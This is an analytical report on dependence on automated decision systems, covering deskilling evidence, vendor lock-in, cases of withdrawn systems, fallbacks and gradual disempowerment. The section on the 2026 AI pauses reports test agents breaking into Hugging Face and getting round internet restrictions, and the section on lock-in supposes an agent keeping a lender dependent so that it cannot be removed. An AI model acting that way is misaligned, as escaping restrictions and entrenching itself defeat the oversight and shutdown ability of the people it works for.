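The paper is theoretical, with no data or simulation. Hila assumes that quality declines but isn't quite consistent about when. In the equation, quality falls from the first user onwards, while the text allows it to rise at first and fall only after a threshold. The equation also covers only delegation. Showing that people are stuck would require a second equation for the value of checking, and a measure of how hard it is to go back to checking.

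Dividing quality by effort is questionable too. Work of quality 20 that takes an effort of 1 scores 20, while work of quality 90 that takes an effort of 10 scores 9. People may value routine emails this way, but it's a strange way to value loan decisions when each default costs the lender 2,700. Hila shows that individual payoffs can keep rising while quality falls, but not that this is happening. Doctors have begun to test one part of the argument, that people lose the ability to judge results.

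### Do people lose the skill?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

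Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations but only 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to work alone.

When the same centres used the software, the rate was 25.3%. This was higher than the current 22.4% without it but lower than the 28.4% before it was introduced, though the second difference could be chance. The doctors may therefore have done at least as well before they had the software. A hospital deciding whether to keep it would probably look only at the current rates and conclude that it helps. So an organisation that doesn't measure its people's performance before it automates may overestimate how much it needs the software.

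The decline has several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the decline, but the patients may have differed in other ways, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, and unusually high figures tend to fall back. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

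The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI. A newer trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

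Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% after it was removed. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 26.7%, then to 27.2%. Neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning, although some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors kept alternating between working with and without the software, and on the days without it they may still have been expecting its prompts. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and had time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the software much, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

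The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, reassuring. In that study, doctors' detection rates without the software held up over three years, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway.

These doctors all kept examining patients themselves, whereas a loan officer whose cases all go to software gets no practice. The type of skill probably also matters. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position or recognising a failed instrument without help. Judging a loan application is more like these mental tasks than like handling the controls.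 The evidence so far gives institutions that stop practising altogether reason to worry about losing skill, but it doesn't show how quickly they lose it or how long people need to regain it.

### Staff, records and contracts

Arthur thought most real cases of lock-in were simpler than his model. People adopt a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, users and other equipment have adapted to it. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways.

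Institutions adapt to software partly by letting people go, but losing staff is a serious obstacle to taking back a decision only if their skills are rare or slow to learn. In April 2020, when the pandemic caused a surge in unemployment claims, Governor Phil Murphy of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's benefit system still ran on it. The state had the right to change the system but was short of people who knew how. Klarna, by contrast, could soon hire customer service staff again.

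The loss of records explaining past decisions can be harder to notice. A loan officer who rejects an applicant may write a note explaining why, and her successors can learn from a few hundred of these notes. Software may store only a score and a result. If the lender later wants people to make the decisions again, it will have thousands of past decisions but few explanations of how anyone weighed a difficult case. A lender can avoid this at little cost by having people decide and explain a small sample of cases every month, which also keeps them in practice.

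Contracts and data formats tie an institution to a particular supplier. Suppose a lender stores ten years of customer data in a vendor's format, and thirty of its other programs read the vendor's output. If adapting each program costs 10,000, leaving costs 300,000 before the lender pays for a replacement. The lender might also have to run both systems side by side for a while to check that they produce the same results.

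The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reported in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud computing customers change provider each year. Some presumably stay because they are satisfied, but the authority also found that technical barriers and fees for moving data made it harder to leave. The British Post Office has repeatedly extended its contract with Fujitsu for Horizon, the accounting system behind its wrongful prosecutions of sub-postmasters.

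Legislators can make switching cheaper. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch and, from January 2027, bans providers from charging them for it. But a customer who switches still has to rewrite the thirty programs and teach the staff a new system.

### Decisions that become data

A system can also become harder to question when its decisions affect what evidence is available about its performance. Once the self-updating credit model stopped lending to people with new jobs, it received no data on whether they would have repaid. A human reviewer who wanted to challenge the model would lack that data too.

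The problem gets worse when new models learn from old decisions. Predictive policing software, which suggests where to send patrols, learns from recorded crime, and police record more crime in places they patrol. Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for one of two neighbourhoods. The police draw a ball, patrol that neighbourhood, and add another ball of the same colour if they discover a crime there. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime than the other, it eventually gets almost all the patrols, and the data seem to justify sending them there.

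Ensign and colleagues also found that the software can be corrected by giving less weight to crimes discovered where it already sends most patrols. A lender can break its own feedback loop by making some loans that the model rates as too risky. Suppose the model puts a group's risk of default at 12%, but somebody suspects it is really 9%. If the lender gains 300 on a good loan and loses 2,700 on a bad one, a test of 1,000 loans would lose 60,000 on average at the 12% rate and earn 30,000 at the 9% rate. The lender could expect about 120 defaults in the first case and 90 in the second. Chance would usually move either number by only about 10, so the test would probably show which rate is right.

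A large lender can easily afford to spend 60,000 to learn whether its software is turning away good customers. Testing the software's advice is harder for the police, because patrolling where it advises against may leave another neighbourhood without help. This kind of dependence therefore goes further when occasionally acting against the system's advice loses more money or does more harm.

### How FICO became part of the mortgage market

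Rules can stop an institution from switching even when it could afford to. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-backed companies that buy US mortgages and guarantee the payments to investors. In 1995 both began to recommend that lenders use FICO scores. They built the scores into their minimum standards and fees, and mortgage insurers and investors came to rely on the scores too. A lender that preferred another score could use it internally, but needed a FICO score to sell the loan to either company.

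FICO released a new general version of its score in 2009 and another, FICO 10T, in 2020, but mortgage lenders kept using versions from the early 2000s because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required them. The lock-in that had secured FICO's position in the mortgage market also made it hard for the company to replace its own product.

In May 2018 Congress told the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which supervises the two companies, to create a process for approving other scores. The agency issued its rule in August 2019. In October 2022 it approved FICO 10T and a rival, VantageScore 4.0, and planned to make lenders supply both for every loan. In July 2025, seven years after the law passed, the agency's director, Bill Pulte, announced that lenders could choose VantageScore 4.0 instead of the old FICO score.

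Part of the delay was political, but replacing a score is also technically difficult. A FICO score of 700 is useful to Fannie Mae because the company knows how millions of borrowers with that score have repaid. The same person might score 720 on VantageScore's scale, so the company can't put the new number into its old fee table. Investors also want to see how the new score would have performed in the past, so in 2024 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published VantageScore figures for old loans. And if lenders can look at both scores and submit the higher one, borrowers will look safer on average without being any safer.

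Meanwhile, FICO raised its prices. Its royalty for a mortgage score was $3.50 in 2024 and $4.95 in 2025. For 2026 it offered a choice between $10 per score and $4.95 per score plus a $33 fee if the loan goes ahead. Lenders normally get three scores per applicant, one for each national credit bureau, so the royalties for one applicant rose from $10.50 in 2024 to $30 under the $10 plan in 2026. FICO said that firms could now buy the scores directly and avoid the bureaus' markup, and that many were already paying about $10. Within days Equifax, one of the bureaus, offered VantageScore 4.0 for $4.50, or free to customers who also bought FICO scores.

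The price increases are fairly good evidence of lock-in, since the cost of calculating a score almost certainly didn't triple. But $30 is small compared with the other costs of a mortgage, so lenders have little reason to take risks with a new score just to avoid the fee. That helps explain why FICO could raise its price even after a competitor won approval.

In 2026, federal policy no longer reserves this market for FICO, but its old scores are still backed by thirty years of loan data and habit. A lender that switches to VantageScore becomes more dependent on the three credit bureaus, which own it. Lenders already have to get a report from each bureau, a requirement the 2025 decision kept.

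### Taking credit ratings out of the rules

Governments have tried to undo a similar arrangement on a much larger scale, the use of credit ratings in financial regulation. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower, such as a company or government, is to repay its bonds. In 1936 US regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals judged speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies, initially Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, to decide how much capital brokers needed. Later rules used ratings to determine which investments money market funds could hold.

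The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that credit rating agencies were in effect selling "regulatory licenses". A company might pay for a high rating even if no investor believed it, because without one many institutions couldn't buy its bonds. The agencies therefore had less to lose from being wrong. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

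Congress responded with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law in July 2010. Federal agencies had a year to find every rule that required the use of credit ratings, and then had to replace the references with their own standards. Private investors could still use ratings.

Another part of the same law immediately showed how dependent the market was. It made rating agencies legally liable for ratings quoted in the documents that companies file when they sell bonds, and the agencies refused to let companies quote them. But SEC rules required issuers of certain securities backed by car loans and other debts to disclose the ratings, so they couldn't issue those securities publicly without the agencies' cooperation. The day after the law was signed, the SEC told Ford's finance company that it would not enforce the disclosure rule, and it later extended this relief indefinitely.

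Section 939A took much longer to carry out. From January 2013, US banks had to judge for themselves whether a bond issuer could meet its commitments. In their capital rules, bank regulators replaced ratings with a formula for securitised loans and, for government debt, a country risk classification from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. The SEC removed ratings from its main rule on money market funds in 2015, and from a rule on securities offerings only in June 2023, thirteen years after the law passed.

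Replacing a flawed measure of risk doesn't guarantee stricter requirements. Section 939A didn't cover state insurance regulators, but they made a similar change on their own. For mortgage securities, they replaced ratings with loss estimates from two investment firms, PIMCO and BlackRock. Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* (2013) that by 2012 insurers had to hold less than $4 billion of capital against these securities, compared with about $19 billion under the old system. The new estimates were not obviously worse at measuring risk, but insurers had a much smaller capital cushion if the estimates turned out to be wrong.

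Private investors went on using ratings in their own guidelines and contracts, and the three largest agencies still account for over 90% of the ratings that the SEC counts. Even the government went back to using ratings in an emergency. When the Federal Reserve set up a programme to buy corporate bonds in March 2020, it generally required companies to have had an investment-grade rating on 22 March, and at first accepted ratings only from the three largest agencies. It had to choose quickly among a huge number of companies, and no other way of choosing was ready.

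This is roughly what Arthur's model would predict. Taking away a legal advantage is like withdrawing a small subsidy from a technology that is already far ahead. But the agencies probably also survived partly because their ratings are useful, since their ratings of ordinary corporate bonds have a much better record than those of mortgage securities. Section 939A made regulators stop requiring people to trust the ratings, but investors kept relying on them.

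### Who gains power from lock-in?

In both cases the vendor, rather than the score or rating itself, gained the most. The company behind the FICO score raised its price, and the company behind the triple-A rating refused permission to quote it. Their customers had to put up with this because leaving was difficult.

The switching cost gives a rough measure of this power. If moving to an equally good rival would cost a lender 300,000, its present vendor can charge up to 300,000 more than the rival before leaving would save the lender money. Over a five-year contract, that is 60,000 a year. The vendor can also change the product. It might alter which past borrowers the model is trained on, and a lender that dislikes the change may find it cheaper to accept it than to leave. The vendor then has power over the lender as well as over the applicants.

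Regulators and rivals can limit a vendor's power, as the FHFA and Equifax did to some extent. The lender also keeps some power, since it usually still sets the cutoff and decides how much to lend. Some people at the lender may even benefit from dependence. Managers can answer complaints by saying they can't change the system, and the few employees who understand the software become hard to fire.

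Lock-in alone is a poor reason to say that software has power. QWERTY has outlasted the companies that made the first typewriters, and no one can easily replace it, but it has no power over typists in the agent-based sense. Suppose that a lender keeps using a scorecard from a bankrupt vendor because thirty other programs depend on its output, and that nobody left at the lender knows how to change it safely. The scorecard makes a substantial difference to applicants, and no one effectively controls it any more, but it fails Lazar's test because it can't do otherwise. It is a hazard, and the lender's managers are responsible for dealing with it.

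The AI agent that handles loan applications could be different if it has its own reasons for its choices, if that is possible, and the lender can't operate without it. The vendor might still hold the power if it can predict how the agent will treat applicants and retrain it when it treats them badly. The agent itself would have power over the applicants only if the vendor couldn't do this, and only over the choices that nobody else controls.

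An off switch wouldn't necessarily change this answer, because a lender that would go bankrupt without the agent will put up with a great deal before switching it off. The case for crediting the agent with power would be even stronger if it worked to keep the lender dependent, for example by advising against training human reviewers or by writing code that only it could maintain. It would then be giving the people who could remove it something to lose, much as La Boétie's tyrant did with his favourites. An investigator would first have to rule out the simpler explanation that the vendor had trained the agent to protect the vendor's sales.

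## How hard has it been to withdraw automated decisions?

All of this software can be turned off, and somebody nearly always has the right to do it, but the time they take varies enormously. The British government dropped an exam-grading algorithm four days after pupils in England saw their results. The Post Office still runs Horizon, an accounting system whose faults the press first reported in 2009.

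### Exam grades in England

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject, but for most classes the exam regulator, Ofqual, used only the ranking. Its algorithm took the school's results from the previous three years, adjusted them for how well that year's pupils had done in earlier exams, calculated how many of each grade the school should get, and assigned the grades in rank order. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in physics, its best physics pupil was unlikely to get it. Classes of five or fewer kept their teachers' predictions, which helped private schools because they tend to have smaller classes.

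In July 2020, the House of Commons Education Committee warned in *Getting the Grades They've Earned* that the grading method might be unfair to some groups. Pupils got their results on Thursday 13 August. About 39% of the grades, some 280,000, were lower than the teachers had predicted. Pupils protested outside the education ministry and lawyers prepared to sue. The following Monday, the government announced that everyone would get the teacher's grade unless the algorithm's was higher.

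The reversal caused problems of its own. The share of A and A* grades rose from about 28% to 38%, and some universities had more qualified applicants than places. But Ofqual already had the teachers' grades, so it could replace hundreds of thousands of decisions without asking anyone to make new ones.

### Benefits in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands

Michigan introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to handle unemployment claims and detect fraud. When a claimant's figures differed from her employer's, the software sent her a questionnaire, and it could find her guilty of fraud if she didn't reply within ten days. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after their benefits ended. Claimants found guilty had to repay the disputed amount plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone accused of wrongly claiming $2,000 owed $10,000 before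 interest. The state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

The state accused about 40,000 people of fraud through its MiDAS software. Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and late that summer the state stopped relying on the software alone to find fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. It kept using MiDAS to process claims, which shows that an organisation can sometimes withdraw a decision without withdrawing the software.

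Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayments from people who had received welfare benefits. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only an annual total, which the scheme divided evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. Her annual income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having earned $500 in every fortnight for which she truthfully reported no income, and bill her for the benefits it calculated she had been overpaid, unless she could find old payslips as proof.

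Robodebt started about 20,000 checks of such discrepancies a week, about as many as staff had previously done in a year. According to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting false debts and victims were collecting examples online. That year a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled several times that such debts had no legal basis. The government kept sending out the bills and did not file an appeal, which would have led to a public ruling. It did not stop relying solely on averaged income until November 2019, just before it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient. By then the government had pursued more than 400,000 people under the scheme.

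The Dutch system SyRI flagged people for officials to investigate for benefit, tax or labour fraud. It combined records from many government bodies, including data on work, debts, housing and benefits, and the government used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. The authorities didn't have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, and there is no reliable count of how many were flagged. The Dutch Council of State, which advises on new laws, criticised the breadth of the data in 2014. Privacy groups and a trade union sued in March 2018. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the government kept the risk model secret, so nobody outside could check it.

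The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended. But in 2024 the Dutch senate approved a broader law on data sharing that critics call "Super SyRI".

### Horizon, still running

Horizon records what Post Office branches sell and pay out, then calculates how much cash each should hold. Sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, were generally liable for shortfalls. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office could demand the money from the sub-postmaster, dismiss her or prosecute her for theft. People made these decisions, but they treated Horizon's figure as proof that money was missing.

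More than 900 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted, according to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* gives a more recent estimate of around 1,000. Many others repaid money they had never taken. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid £1.73 billion in compensation to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

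The magazine Computer Weekly published seven victims' stories in May 2009, and sub-postmasters formed an action group that September. The Post Office had stopped prosecuting people over Horizon shortfalls by about 2015. It spent more than £100 million trying to stop the sub-postmasters proving in court that Horizon was to blame, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. It lost in the High Court in December 2019.

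Replacing the software has been much harder than stopping the prosecutions. The Post Office signed its contract with the supplier, Fujitsu, in July 1999. When it extended the contract to March 2024, it added terms to make leaving easier, including access to Fujitsu's intellectual property and help in handing over to a new supplier. It then needed more extensions, including one to March 2026, which is described in the Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement*. The latest lasts until 31 March 2027, and the Post Office says it may need another 6 to 12 months after that.

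Meanwhile the Post Office abandoned its attempt to build a replacement itself and planned to spend £492 million on outside suppliers, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. In 2026 it chose Accenture and OneView Commerce. According to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*, Accenture will take over running Horizon from Fujitsu while both companies build the new systems, so Horizon will still be in use after Fujitsu leaves. The Post Office expected to sign the contracts in early June, but Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026) reported that one was still unsigned on 17 June. OneView Commerce (2026) announced in late August that it had signed a £141 million contract for new tills, which it will introduce in phases, but gave no completion date.

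The version of Horizon in use today is more reliable than the early ones, as the High Court accepted in 2019, so keeping it is less risky than it may seem. But in a 2024 survey for the public inquiry, about seven in ten sub-postmasters said they had seen an unexplained discrepancy since January 2020.

### Why some took days and others years

The table counts each delay from the first major public challenge, so it understates the delay for organisations whose own staff or advisers knew of the problem earlier, such as the Australian government.

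| System | People affected | Public challenge | Use stopped | Delay | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam algorithm | About 280,000 grades lowered | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | 4 days | Protests and the threat of lawsuits |
| MiDAS fraud findings | About 40,000 accused | April 2015 | Late summer 2015 | 4–5 months | Lawsuit and public criticism |
| SyRI | Unknown | March 2018 | February 2020 | Almost 2 years | Court ruling |
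| Robodebt | More than 400,000 | January 2017 | November 2019 | Almost 3 years | Test case |
| Horizon as grounds for prosecution | Around 1,000 prosecuted | May 2009 | About 2015 | About 6 years | Campaign and outside investigation |
| Horizon software | All branches | May 2009 | Still in use in late 2026 | Over 17 years so far | Replacement under way |

Most of these delays had little to do with technical dependence. Horizon was an exception, because thousands of Post Office branches needed it to sell stamps and pay out cash. But Australia could have stopped sending unlawful bills in 2017 without any public service collapsing. The government would have lost savings it had already counted in its budget, and ministers would have had to admit a mistake. Michigan collected tens of millions of dollars in penalties through MiDAS. The defence "we can always switch it off" can therefore fail even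 when switching off would be easy, because the people in charge may not want to.

Pupils could see the harm from the exam algorithm immediately. They all received their grades on the same morning, and many knew roughly what their teachers had expected. Sub-postmasters each saw only their own shortfall, and the Post Office told some of them that nobody else was having trouble. The people SyRI flagged were in the worst position to object because they might never find out they had been flagged, so organisations had to sue on their behalf.

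Organising helped victims but didn't guarantee a quick result. The sub-postmasters formed an action group within months of the first press report and still needed ten years to win in court. Most convictions still stood when a television drama made the scandal famous in January 2024. That May, after ordinary appeals had overturned just over 100, the government passed a law to overturn about 900, according to Flinders in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*. Pupils and their parents were also a much larger group of voters, and they needed an answer before university places filled up. A deadline like that puts more pressure on a government than a lone defendant's legal bills, which mostly put pressure on her.

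An agency that quietly drops a bad system rarely makes the news, so five famous failures can't show how long withdrawal usually takes. In *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022), Joanna Redden and colleagues identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled. Agencies often did so because they doubted the system worked, and legal action was only one of several causes. So withdrawal is not rare. But the list contains only systems that somebody stopped, and nobody knows how many equally bad ones are still running.

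### The presumption that the computer is right

Sub-postmasters who went to court also faced an unhelpful rule of evidence. A 1984 law had required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the records. Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission. Since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If the defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

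Automated decisions are hard to challenge because the evidence is usually inside the system. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that sub-postmasters could show the jury only the shortfalls, while the Post Office could get information about faults from Fujitsu but had no similar duty to reveal them.

Even a computer system that works properly almost all the time can cause most of the shortfalls that courts hear about, so the general reliability of computers is not enough to justify the presumption. Suppose a network of 10,000 branches produces 50 sets of accounts per branch each year, or 500,000 in total, and a fault creates a false shortfall in one set out of 10,000. That makes 50 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 25, two-thirds of all shortfalls are computer errors, even though 99.99% of the accounts have no such error. Courts see the shortfalls but not the hundreds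 of thousands of accounts that balanced. Prosecutors therefore need to know how often an alleged theft turns out to be an error, rather than how often the system fails.

It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the wrongful convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says there is no known sub-postmaster's case in which anybody quoted the presumption. The UK government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and rightly says that a different presumption wouldn't stop people from misleading a court. But a rule can affect a case without anyone mentioning it. A lawyer who expects the court to trust the computer may advise an innocent client to plead guilty in the hope of avoiding prison.

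The government asked for views on reforming the legal presumption about computer evidence between January and April 2025. In February 2026 Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to bring back the 1984 test but withdrew it after the minister offered to look for a solution (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The presumption was still in place on 10 March, when peers discussed changing the rules of criminal procedure instead. The crossbench peer Beeban Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant would make her case without proper access to the system (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Stockwood, a business minister, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion" (Global Relay, *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer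 evidence*).

Reform is hard because the 1984 test, if it returned unchanged, might apply to every text message and social media post in a criminal trial. The government would prefer to cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection, and leave out what a device records. This is a sensible place to start, but the boundary isn't obvious, because the government counts breathalyser readings as recordings even though a breathalyser also has to calculate its result.

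Michigan and Australia produced a similar effect without any rule about computers. MiDAS treated people who didn't respond as guilty, and Robodebt made people disprove a debt with payslips that could be years old. The cheapest reform may therefore be to require a benefits agency to produce evidence before it sends a demand, so that it can no longer profit when a claimant can't explain what the software did.

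### The AI pauses of 2026

AI developers have stopped some of their own work much faster than the Post Office did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused one type of training for its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

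On 20 September an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and within five days announced a wider pause on training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

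These pauses are decent evidence that a developer can stop quickly when it is worried enough, even in a competitive market. They provide little evidence about how much users depend on AI systems, because a company can't have built its work around GPT-6.1 Astra if it never had access to it, and an unfinished training run has no customers. The pause on using tools may have been a better test of dependence, since OpenAI's own researchers rely on agents, but they presumably could still use older models.

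The August pause was also short, lasting two weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. Such a short pause doesn't show that the company could hold back for a year while its rivals continued.

The sudden loss of a model that thousands of businesses had used for a year or more would measure dependence far better than a cancelled launch does. Some businesses could switch to another model the same afternoon, but others might find that their instructions, checks and staff training suited only the old one. The measure would be how many kept working and what it cost them. The loss could come without warning, because the developer decides when to withdraw a model, and a lender that uses it may have little say.

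### Keeping a way back

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate decisions may keep effective decision rights and the option to replace whatever they delegated to. Such options tend to decay if unused, but organisations have several ways to maintain them. The evidence for these methods is mostly individual cases, some from outside AI.

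A fallback is another way of making a decision, ready before anyone needs it. The exam algorithm shows how much this helps, although Ofqual had a fallback partly by luck, because it had collected the teachers' predictions for a different purpose. In March 2019 the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro lost thousands of computers to an attack with ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. The BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* (2019) describes how some plants kept going by hand and on paper, with help from retired workers who remembered the old methods. The attack was still expensive, even though the fallback worked.

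Norsk Hydro tested its fallback in an emergency, which is a bad time to discover what is missing. A lender could instead turn its software off for one day every few months. It might learn that staff can still judge applications but can't send refusal letters, because the vendor's program writes them.

How many staff a lender needs to keep depends on how long it would take to hire and train more. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications a month and each reviewer can handle 500. If it keeps one reviewer and loses its software, 500 applications pile up each month. If hiring and training takes three months, 1,500 people will be waiting when the new reviewers start. With two new reviewers, the three can handle 1,500 applications a month, 500 more than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another three months. A lender that could train people in two weeks would need far less spare capacity. Keeping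 one reviewer is still much better than keeping none, because she can handle urgent cases and teach the new staff.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit plan for any technology supplier they depend on for a critical or important function. They must test the plan sufficiently, review it periodically and identify alternatives, and their contracts must provide for a transition period. This addresses the right problem, but the law is too recent to show whether firms can leave when they need to. The Post Office's experience isn't encouraging. It had exit terms in its contract years ago and is still using Horizon, because the terms gave it help with leaving but didn't provide a replacement system. Regulators should therefore ask for the results of a trial move as well as the plan.

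A system with an expiry date ends unless somebody justifies keeping it, rather than continuing until somebody stops it. The section of the Patriot Act that the US government had used to collect Americans' phone records lapsed in March 2020 because Congress failed to renew it. But the Post Office extended Horizon's contract each time it was due to expire, because letting it lapse would have closed the tills. Expiry dates are therefore most useful for systems like Robodebt, which an organisation could do without but has little incentive to stop.

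A second supplier helps only if it can do the same job. NASA paid both Boeing and SpaceX to develop capsules for carrying astronauts. When Boeing's capsule had thruster problems in 2024, NASA brought the crew home in SpaceX's, although they had to wait until March 2025. The Post Office's two new suppliers don't offer this protection, because a branch will need both Accenture, which will run the central systems, and OneView, which will run the tills. To keep an alternative available, a lender could send a tenth of its applications to another vendor's model. This would keep the connection working and show where the two models disagree. The lender would also need to check that the two vendors' products aren't built on the same underlying model.

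## Could many small delegations add up to a permanent loss of control?

A lender with a tested fallback, a few practised reviewers and a second vendor can take its decisions back. But it also depends on credit bureaus, suppliers, government agencies and other organisations that are delegating decisions too. Each of them might be able to stop delegating on its own, even if all of them together could not. According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, humans could lose influence over society in this way.

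### Six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build the thesis from six claims.

1. People influence large systems such as the economy, the state and culture, and these systems shape people's lives in turn. At present they give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human work and thought to function.
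3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads between them. A company can spend money to change the law, then use the new law to make more money.
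6. If they all drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence what happens, and might eventually struggle even to feed themselves.

The second claim contains the central mechanism, which is that companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and because her own work earns her the money. Kulveit and colleagues note that US consumers account for about 70% of the country's spending and that workers receive about 60% of its income. If AI did the work, wages would disappear, and companies would have less reason to produce what former workers want.

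Governments also have selfish reasons to look after their citizens. Suppose a year of schooling costs a government 10 and raises the taxes it later collects from the pupil by 15. The government gains 5 by teaching her, even if it cares nothing about her. If AI does most of the work and her schooling adds only 3 to future taxes, the government loses 7. It may still pay for her schooling because voters insist or officials think it is right, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

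Political scientists have studied a similar situation in "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil. Their rulers need less from the public and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Governments also rely on soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order, as Harald Jäger did at the Berlin Wall, and AI could replace many of them too.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human followers.

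All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power. Companies adopt AI to save money, governments to keep up with rivals, and individuals because a chatbot is patient and available at any hour. People may also stop training for a job before software can do it well. A student who expects AI to take over accounting has a reason not to study it, and firms that expect the same have less reason to train new accountants. The supply of accountants then shrinks, which makes automation more necessary.

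Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy part of society to repair a failing one can simply move the problem. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can eat, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them, so the repair works only as long as the state acts in their interest.

### Does being needed protect people?

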